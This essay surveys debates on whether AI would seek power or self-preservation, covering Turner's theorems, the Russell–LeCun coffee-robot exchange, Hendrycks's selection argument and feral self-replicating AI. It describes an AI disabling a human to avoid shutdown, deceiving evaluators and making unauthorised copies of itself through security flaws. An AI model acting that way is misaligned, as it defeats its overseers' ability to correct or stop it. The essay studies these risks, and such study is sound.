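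Suppose an agent can either be shut down or continue to one of three other outcomes, and each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite. Shutdown is the favourite with probability 1/4, so continuing is the better choice with probability 3/4. If continuing gives access to *n* outcomes, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 9/10 for nine outcomes and 99/100 for ninety-nine. None of these agents values survival for its own sake, and some of them prefer to be off.

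In this result, survival is better for most of these agents only because it lets them choose what happens next. If continuing instead led to one of the three outcomes at random, an agent would have to compare the value of shutdown with the average value of the other three. If the distribution of values is symmetric, that average is as likely to be lower than the value of shutdown as higher, so the probability that continuing is better falls to 1/2.

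### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of decision-making, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The model has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent takes an action that determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

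One illustration is the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that it can never leave, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other states. The argument ignores the game's normal score and allows any state to carry any reward. If a reward function makes it best to die immediately, swapping the reward for "game over" with the reward for some state in which a living player could remain makes it best to stay alive. Every reward function that favours dying therefore has a partner that favours living.

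It follows that shuffling a given set of rewards among the states in every possible way produces at least as many arrangements that favour staying alive as dying. When an agent that survives can settle in two or more places, a clear majority of the arrangements favour survival for some sets of rewards. This version of the theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Since designers often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, the same reasoning applies to an off switch.

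Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how much reward it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards vary evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3. But seeking power is not always the best strategy. In one example, one route leads to three possible endings and another leads to two of them. The first route gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but the second is optimal for two-thirds of the random reward functions because the first route is longer.

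The theorem assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy and can see the complete state of its world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely act optimally and that most real tasks hide some information, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The theorem also counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, while developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they do not know when an agent's pursuit of power would take power from others.

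In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner later called it a misconception that a reward function specifies an AI's goals. Reward changes the network during training, but the trained system may not be trying to get reward. A theorem about what would maximise reward therefore applies to a trained AI only if the AI has learned to maximise reward.

The philosopher David Thorstad examined several theorems of this kind in 2024. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reports Thorstad's conclusion that they do not show what they are supposed to show and do not strongly support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney adds that the theorems rely on narrow assumptions about the agent's goal and surroundings. One, for example, assumes an agent that divides resources among separate regions according to fixed rules. Bostrom's claim is about what would help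 in "a wide range of situations", and a result about that agent is weak evidence for it.

### Random goals and trained goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's goals would be random, but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. He points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

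Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random across complete descriptions of how the world might go. These descriptions include what Sia does along the way, so she may dislike interrupting her calculation of pi as strongly as she likes having more digits. In a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. Over longer sequences of choices, Gallow finds that she tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her current desires and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources.

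The bias towards keeping desires comes from the same arithmetic as the shutdown example. Suppose that Sia can choose freely between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but will certainly take the first if she changes them. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to a third. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better choice two times in three.

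A bias towards having more choices can lead to strange behaviour. In Gallow's example, Sia can end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. She is more likely to play than to stop, because most of the plans open to her begin with playing. Gallow also notes two opposing effects on whether Sia seeks power. Power opens up more later choices, so there are more plans that involve seeking it, which makes her more likely to choose one. But those plans leave more to chance, which makes her less likely to, and Gallow does not know which effect is stronger. Even when Sia is biased towards an option, she may be unlikely to choose it. Similarly, a person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either.

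Gallow's results depend heavily on what he treats as random. If an agent's desires cover every detail of its own conduct, it may hate gaining power, and this possibility cancels much of the advantage of having it. The shutdown example leaves out such details and gives a stronger result. Neither model resembles how developers produce AI. Gallow agrees it is a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something chosen at random, but he sets this aside.

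This is the most important weakness in the probability arguments, but correcting for it could raise some risks as well as lower others. Developers can try to train an AI to stop when told to, and calculations about random goals cannot show whether they will succeed. But developers also train AIs to complete tasks. In the shutdown example, a quarter of the random agents prefer to be off. An agent trained to complete software projects would seldom prefer to be off in the middle of one, unless it had also been trained to accept interruption. Trained goals may therefore give an AI a more reliable reason to survive than random goals would. They may also give it less reason to seek unlimited power, because most tasks are small and have an end.

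Tarsney defends part of the original claim. He shows that, for an agent whose goals we know nothing about, power is a convergent instrumental goal to some degree on several definitions. But he also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. For example, an agent might have to choose between controlling a laboratory and controlling a newspaper. Each would let it do things that the other would not, so nobody can tell which it will choose without knowing what it wants.

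An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Whatever its goal, an option that lets it bring about any outcome is at least as good as every alternative, as long as it loses nothing by taking that option. The argument that an AI would seek power is therefore weak for an office assistant choosing between two software tools, and much stronger for a superintelligence that could take over the world. Tarsney does not conclude that catastrophe is likely, because he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of AI agents.

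### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public online exchange from September 2019 in which AI researchers argued about survival as a means to other goals. It began with an essay in which Yann LeCun, then a leader of AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador denied that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied with a toy problem. A robot earns reward only by fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

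LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to survive and people can turn it off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way to correct it later. He added that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would always win if it had similar computing power.

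Zador questioned whether killing the human would be the best solution in real life. He argued that a robot that was not all-powerful would risk retaliation, and that an all-powerful one could protect its switch in many other ways, such as putting a force field around it. He compared Russell's answer to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural choice. Russell replied that he had only described the best solution to the problem as he had defined it. He added that one of the things he wanted to avoid was a robot nobody could ever switch off.

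By this stage LeCun and Russell were mainly disagreeing about how reliably engineers would avoid or correct bad objectives. LeCun accepted that a badly designed objective could produce dangerous behaviour, but he compared the worry to fearing that cars would be built without brakes, which nobody would be foolish enough to do. Russell answered that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he saw as an ordinary correction of a bad side effect. Russell took it as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. The example supports LeCun's belief that people notice and fix mistakes, but Facebook's software had no plan to prevent the fix, and a system that understood what its engineers were about to do might have one.

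Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, tried to summarise the two sides and suggested that they differed over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity. Turner later called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an AI learns to seek it, given its environment and what we know about its objective. He also found a logical error in the essay's subtitle, which inferred that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. Even if evolution always produces such an instinct, something else might produce one too.

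LeCun also said in 2019 that the discussion was premature because nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. That reason no longer holds, since AI agents can now plan and carry out long tasks. His argument about safeguards still matters, and it now depends on how well developers can make the safeguards work.

### Does every agent work out that it must survive?

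Geoffrey Hinton made a very strong version of the argument to Quanta Magazine in 2026. He expects any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals to make survival one of them. Even if nobody tells the agent to survive, he said, "it will derive this goal". Melanie Mitchell replied that people do not behave this way. Someone fetching a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She added that nobody expects a video generator to plot against its own shutdown, and suspected that people imagine such plots in chatbots because chatbots use language.

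Mitchell's example is a good argument against the idea that every small task leads to a struggle for power. But a person fetching coffee looks before crossing the road, partly because an accident would stop them from bringing it back. People have many other goals, little chance of seizing the world's resources, and good reason to expect punishment if they try. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about how an agent with one goal and far greater power would behave.

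Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity for it, just as a state can seek power without destroying its rivals. The state may care somewhat about the welfare of people in other countries. An AI would need a similar concern or a practical reason for restraint, and instrumental convergence does not provide either.

Hinton's claim is too strong as well. An agent may be able to form subgoals and still have a goal that its survival does not serve. An essay in Human Progress observes that no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. Unlike the goal of Omohundro's robot, the program's goal covers only the moves of a game, not the computer it runs on. The essay recommends giving AI goals with the same kind of limit, such as "do this only while you are running and always obey further instructions". It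 also suggests setting the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown at all.

An agent that really had such a limited goal would have much less reason to resist, but it is hard to make sure that an agent has one. A penalty for resistance can affect training only when the developers or their software detect the resistance, and, as Turner warned, a trained system may not be pursuing the reward its developers defined. The essay shows that intelligence does not make a survival motive inevitable, but it does not establish which goals training will produce.

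### How this motive differs from an animal's

A hunted animal is afraid whether or not it has a job to finish. The coffee robot presses the button only because it calculates that doing so serves its goal, and it would just as readily accept destruction if that got the coffee delivered sooner. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) likewise attributes self-protective behaviour in AI agents to the combination of their goal, environment and available actions, and sees no evidence of a survival drive like an animal's.

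An agent's reason to survive also depends on its task. An agent guarding a building for ten years has a reason to protect itself throughout, and might prefer a brief shutdown for repairs to a breakdown later. An agent translating one letter has a reason to keep running for only a few seconds. A bomb-disposal robot may do its job best by letting the bomb destroy it. The reason to survive disappears once an agent finishes its task or finds that it can do nothing more to help. An agent whose task has no end, such as calculating the digits of pi, may never reach that point.

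Chin concludes that engineers would have to change something inside the system to restrain an inner drive, but that when self-protection comes from incentives, they can also change the goal they give the agent, the information it receives, the actions it can take and how people supervise it.

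## What evolution did to animals and what selection does to AI

Hunted animals have an inborn fear because those without it left fewer descendants. AI might acquire a similar drive if something like natural selection acted on it.

### Intelligence without a survival instinct

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and they point out that this ability does not supply the goal. Intelligence evolved in living things because it helped them survive and reproduce, and even very simple organisms have instincts that serve those ends. Among primates, intelligence also helped individuals dominate their group and so have more offspring, which is why people associate it with wanting to be in charge. But Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence no more creates a wish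 to dominate than horns do. AI did not go through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so they conclude that its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

Zador and LeCun suggest that the link between intelligence and dominance would seem less obvious if humans had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. Zador and LeCun infer that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

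The elephant example is good evidence about dominance but not about survival, because a female elephant with no interest in rank still avoids danger and protects her calf. It also suggests why dominance appears where it does. Male elephants fight because fighting helps decide which of them reproduce, and testosterone helps produce that behaviour. If a contest decided which AIs people copied, traits that helped an AI win could become common too. Zador and LeCun's argument assumes that there is no such contest, or that people can set its terms.

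### Natural selection among AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the contest has already begun. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so their agents will differ in goals, knowledge and planning ability.
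- Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before.
- Differing fitness: some variants spread more than others. People copy and imitate the AIs that serve them best and drop the rest.

The conditions for natural selection do not require genes, bodies or sex. Hendrycks illustrates them with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as it failed to keep up with changes in websites, and Microsoft switched to a new browser built on the same technology as the rival browser Chrome.

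Hendrycks then argues that usefulness is only one of the traits that would help an AI spread. If one AI is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would cause chaos, people will switch off the first more often, and AIs like the second will become more common. This can happen without either AI understanding it, whereas instrumental convergence requires an agent that works out that survival would serve its goal. Hendrycks also expects an AI instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that must never break it, because it has more options.

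Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, but he means only that they spread an AI's own information, often at the expense of others. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense without being wicked. Hendrycks acknowledges that this selfishness does not always involve seeking power or preserving oneself, since an agent may spread more of its information by giving resources to its offspring or dying for its relatives. He also counts an AI as selfish if it automates a job and leaves people unemployed, a standard that would include a spreadsheet program that put bookkeepers out of work. His argument therefore gives reason to expect behaviour that could harm people, but much less reason to expect greed or fear.

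One reply is that people, not nature, choose which AIs to keep. Hendrycks anticipated this, arguing that competition leaves developers little choice, because a company that selects against profitable but selfish traits may lose to one that does not. If choosing an AI for its competitiveness counts as natural selection, he writes, then "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

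### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI may well meet Lewontin's conditions, but these are only a minimum. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit traits from one or a few parents with high but imperfect accuracy, and small variations keep appearing, which usually make only small differences to fitness. Marginal cases lack some of these features. For example, empires grow and defeat one another but have no distinct offspring, and most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating.

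On this scale, AI development is a marginal case. Companies borrow from their competitors, so lines of descent mix. Engineers often replace a large part of a design at once, whereas biological evolution mostly makes small changes. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which versions to develop and release. Models such as GPT-4 don't produce their successors by competing and leaving slightly altered copies of themselves.

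Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better model. Biologists usually call animals domesticated when humans control their reproduction. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets a broad definition that includes breeding, then predicts the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

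The criticism is right that Lewontin's conditions alone do not imply selfish AI, but Hendrycks's point about competition needs a separate answer. Boudry and Friederich look for one in older industries. Flying became much safer even as airlines competed fiercely, because passengers wanted safety and regulators required it. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They compare AI developers to breeders who selected plants deliberately but knew nothing about DNA and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

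A domesticated AI is not necessarily safe either, since an army could breed AIs to kill, as some breeders produce fighting dogs. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a version for general readers, adds that thousands of years of breeding have not removed the survival instinct from cattle, sheep or pigs, which still kick and bleat in distress. In a Douglas Adams novel, a cow recommends cuts of its own body to diners, and Boudry would like AI to resemble that cow. Farmers started with animals that already feared death, but AI developers may not have to remove such a fear unless their methods introduce it.

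### Selecting for two traits at once

A breeder who selects for one trait often changes another. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a general formula for such changes, the Price equation:

change in a trait's average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average change from parent to offspring

Here *z* is the trait and *w* is an individual's fitness divided by the average fitness. The covariance (Cov) is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. If fitness depends linearly on the traits and offspring resemble their parents on average, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the breeder's equation, Δ*z* = *G*β. *G* contains the heritable variances and covariances of the traits, and β measures how strongly the breeder selects for or against each trait directly.

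The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no study. Developers compare many versions of an AI agent on task completion and on persistence, meaning a tendency to carry on despite obstacles, including instructions to stop. Each trait has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5, so agents that complete more tasks also tend to be more persistent. The developers select for completion with a strength of +1 and against persistence with a strength of −0.2. The averages then change as follows:

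- Completion: (1 × 1) + (0.5 × −0.2) = +0.9
- Persistence: (0.5 × 1) + (1 × −0.2) = +0.3

Persistence rises even though the developers select against it, because selecting for completion raises it more than the penalty lowers it. A penalty of −0.5 would hold persistence steady. A penalty of −0.6 would lower it by 0.1, but completion would then rise by only 0.7. A rival that ignores persistence would gain 1.0 in completion, while its agents' persistence would rise by 0.5. This is a small version of Hendrycks's worry about competition, and it shows that developers may not get docile AI even if they prefer it.

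Breeding for docility can still succeed in this example if the penalty is stronger. The covariance is also an assumption. If it were zero, the original penalty would lower persistence by 0.2, and if it were negative, selection for completion would lower persistence further. A high persistence score is also not enough to establish a survival drive, because an agent could earn it by retrying a failed download or by ignoring an order to stop. Developers could measure these behaviours separately and penalise only the disobedience. Unlike dog breeders, they can also retrain the version they have chosen, which changes the second term of the Price equation. Retraining that lowered persistence by 0.4 would more than cancel the rise from selection.

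All of these remedies require developers to detect the trait. Harris models a future in which AIs design their successors while humans decide which of them receive computing power. If an AI can get more resources by deceiving its evaluators than through ability alone, selection increases both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would stop an AI from gaining resources by charming a judge, but it would not solve the problem in the example, where excessive persistence comes with real success.

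Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides selfish aims from its breeders must already have them, so its deception cannot explain where the aims came from. This is a fair reply to stories about a plotting AI, but it does not apply to Harris's result, which requires only that misleading behaviour benefits the program. Harris's result does not imply animal drives either, because in his model a program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do, and a program could succeed by designing a better replacement.

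### AI that goes feral

Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection would be dangerous. Farm animals go feral when they escape and breed without human control. AIs could go feral in a similar way if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of this to produce AIs "with animal-like agency", which might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army confining millions of robots in a walled park, where the robots would fight for control of the factory that builds more of them.

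In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that current trends could soon produce AI capable of evolving. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they lose control. In ecosystems, selfish replication leads to cheating, parasitism and deception "even in very simple systems". For example, Tierra, a simulated world where small programs compete for memory and processing time, has produced parasites and parasites of those parasites. These programs have almost no intelligence and no human text to imitate, so competition to replicate is enough to produce selfish behaviour.

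Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, denies that the most advanced AI is close to this. Müller's team cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself over many generations. Boudry points out that humans chose the programming tests that largely determine which versions are used to produce new ones. The team also objected that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect how easily the animals can be controlled, while developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make moves on a board, while an agent that can write software and persuade people has abilities it could use to avoid control, even if it does not yet have a motive to do so.

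Müller's team added that many people now shape AI. Anyone can modify a model whose weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are public. Website owners may prefer versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may prefer versions that are good at attacks. Boudry compares these people to the many independent breeders who bred dogs for different traits, and thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish in the same way. He is right that people guide this selection, but it could still produce an AI that harms everyone except its breeder.

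Boudry restated his position in March 2026 in the essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. Animals do not usually set out to spread their genes, he explains. Evolution gave them more immediate goals, such as food, safety, status and friendship, which usually helped their ancestors reproduce. An animal has to stay alive to pursue nearly all of these, so self-preservation became central. Boudry thinks people wrongly expect the same structure in AI because, until recently, evolved creatures were the only agents they knew. He considers escape and uncontrolled replication the most likely way to create a rogue AI by accident, and would probably ban self-replicating AIs.

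In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry later distinguished two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature has lasting drives, tied to a sense of self, that it brings to every situation, while a digital system has a narrow target that applies only in certain contexts. This distinction supports his claim that today's AI lacks animal drives, but an agent like Russell's coffee robot could still resist shutdown to reach a narrow target.

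Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep multiplying faster than people removed them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure how close a given system is to meeting such conditions.

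Boudry concedes that developers may have to judge AI by its behaviour, as breeders did with animals for millennia, and that feral AI would be hard to eliminate. Any incomplete attempt would leave the most resistant versions to multiply, as happens when antibiotics fail to kill all the bacteria. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The comparison with parasites, which need living hosts, would hold only while an AI needed people to supply its electricity and hardware.

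If humans lost control of AI, selection would not necessarily become blind. Boudry and Friederich expect a highly intelligent AI to plan its own improvement, which would leave little room for blind selection to instil a survival instinct. But planning does not guarantee a good aim. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares three processes: natural selection, one in which learned improvements pass to the next generation, and one in which the system also chooses its own variations. When learning works well enough, the third adapts fastest, but if the system's objective is mistaken, it also reaches the behaviour which that objective rewards sooner.

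### Pressures on animals and on language models

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), compares the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. An animal must keep its body alive in a dangerous world. According to Karpathy, natural selection gave animals drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, as well as ready-made responses such as fear, anger and disgust. Social animals did better if they could form bonds and alliances and tell friends from enemies. The need to explore favoured curiosity and play. Failure at almost any important task could kill an animal, so it needed broadly reliable abilities.

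Karpathy says language models are shaped by imitation of human text, rewards for solving problems and, increasingly, tests of which version keeps more people using the product each day. He calls this "commercial evolution" and says it is less about a tribe surviving in the jungle than about solving the problem or getting the upvote. In his view, models can be brilliant at one task and poor at another partly because a model does not die if it miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

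Training on task reward favours whatever behaviour raises the score. Karpathy expects it to give models an urge to guess what kind of task they face to collect the reward. Such training could produce diligence, persistence or attempts to cheat the test, but a coding exercise does not reward hunger, sexual jealousy or care of young. It could reward self-protection if a system repeatedly scored better by avoiding interruption, but the system might then learn a habit suited to those exercises rather than a general fear of death.

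Selection for user approval has a closer human parallel. Karpathy says it makes a model crave upvotes and flatter people, much as a person who needs to be liked might. But a model could learn to flatter without needing company. Hendrycks says people may also be more willing to protect an AI that is charming or pleads not to be turned off, whether or not it feels anything. If companies kept such models because customers grew attached to them, commercial selection would make outward signs of affection and fear more common.

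The most direct way for AI to acquire human-like motives is by imitating text, because people have written about all of their motives. Natural selection shaped those motives, so it can influence AI through human writing, a possibility that Zador and LeCun's argument leaves out. But a model learns to imitate many characters, so imitation alone does not determine which motives, if any, will guide its own actions.

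In an interview excerpted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025), Karpathy was hesitant to draw lessons from animal brains because developers train AI systems by imitation, not by evolution. He called the resulting systems "ghosts or spirits". He also thought that developers could and should make them somewhat more animal-like over time.

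## Whether AI had to be built by decoding the brain

In the 2000s, the best-known forecaster of superintelligence and many others expected engineers to learn how to build a mind by reverse-engineering the brain. If they had been right, claim B would be true, and whoever built the first superintelligence would have understood the brain's motives and could have chosen which to copy. The forecaster did not have in mind Karpathy's "ghosts", which learn by imitating text.

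### Kurzweil, Allen and the complexity brake

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* also predicted that machine intelligence would far surpass all human intelligence combined by around 2045 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). He expected to get the computing power from faster chips and the design from the brain. He reasoned that brain scanners were also improving exponentially, so neuroscientists would model the brain region by region and engineers would build the principles they found into machines.

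Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain science, replied in an October 2011 article with his colleague Mark Greaves. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are only three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. He expected none of them to succeed by 2045, mainly because of what he called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the passage in which he and Greaves observed that the more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more.

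In the reply reposted in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of Kurzweil's book without answering its arguments. One of those arguments was that the brain's basic design must be much simpler than its trillions of connections suggest, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only part of that concerns the brain. This counts against claim B at least as much as it supports Kurzweil's route. If a short design can produce a mind by learning, engineers might write a different short design and let it learn, without decoding the finished brain.

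Allen allowed for an AI made from scratch, so he did not quite hold claim B. He thought that AI research was progressing too slowly and would meet a complexity brake of its own. AI Impacts points out that he gave no measure of how far either field had to go, and without one, one cannot conclude from slow progress that a field will miss a particular date. Alex Knapp's objection in the dispute over Stross's essay had come closer to claim B.

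The European Union funded an attempt to simulate the human brain, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. In 2009, Markram had said that scientists could build a working model of a human brain within ten years. When the project ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases and software for neuroscientists but no simulated human brain. By then, millions of people were using ChatGPT, whose makers had not tried to simulate a brain.

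### Aircraft do not flap

People who reject claim B often compare AI to aircraft, as Anissimov did. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. Around 1800 the English engineer George Cayley worked out that a flying machine could separate the two, with a fixed wing for lift and another device for thrust. The Wright brothers got the idea of twisting the wings for balance from watching birds, but they chose their wing shape by testing small models in a wind tunnel. They did not need to know how feathers grow or how a pigeon's brain controls its muscles.

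The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on birds and planes argues that evolution tends to produce complicated and mysterious designs even where a simple one would work, so the brain's complexity is very weak evidence that AI must be hard to build. This is a good answer to the complexity brake. But the comparison cannot show that intelligence resembles flight, and in 2011 nobody could test designs for minds the way engineers test aircraft designs in a wind tunnel.

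Engineers can measure how well a neural network predicts text it has never seen, so they can compare two designs without a theory of why one is better. Most of the progress in AI came from two general methods, learning and the kind of search that the chess computer Deep Blue used. In 2017 the company DeepMind combined them in AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess, played millions of games against itself and then beat the strongest chess program of the day. Both methods improve with more computing power, without needing more biological detail.

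### What AI took from the brain

AI still owes something to neuroscience. An artificial neuron, the descendant of McCulloch and Pitts's on-off switch, multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

A common choice of *f* replaces negative sums with zero. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the weights are 2 and −3, and *b* is zero, the neuron outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the sum falls to −1 and the neuron outputs zero. A real neuron does far more, but a large network of these units can learn almost any pattern.

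Vision research supplied a second idea. In work that began in the late 1950s, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. A reader commenting on the 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* explains that these cells feed deeper layers that recognise more complex features. Image-recognition networks are arranged similarly, combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects.

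Reinforcement learning has a more complicated history. Its founders drew on psychologists' experiments with animals but worked out the mathematics largely on their own. One of their algorithms later helped to explain the brain. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that certain dopamine cells in monkeys fire much as the algorithm would predict, in proportion to the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got.

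Much of the brain's design was not carried over into language models. They use a design called the transformer, in which the network learns how much each piece of text should draw on earlier pieces, and nobody copied that pattern from a brain. The same reader of Slate Star Codex wrote that general intelligence would surely require the feedback loops that fill most of the cortex. A typical language model has no such loops within the network, although it reads back its own output as it writes.

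The brain's learning rule is missing too. Engineers train networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error *L* and then changes the weight by a small step in the direction that reduces it:

change in *w* = −η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. Neuroscientists have not found the brain doing this calculation, and it is hard to see how it could, since precise information about the error would have to travel backwards through many layers of cells. Finally, engineers copied a way that animals learn from reward, but left out the drives: hunger, thirst, pain and anything else that animals find rewarding or punishing. The reward in their systems is whatever number they choose to supply.

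### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 systems of this kind began to solve problems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. If it is true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are nearly 38 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

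On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Its 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis and not some similar statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. One of these programs went through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results without finding an error (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof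 of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Alpöge contributed a good deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which he describes choosing two ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His involvement makes it harder to say how much Claude could have done alone, but it does not support claim B, because he contributed mathematics, not neuroscience.

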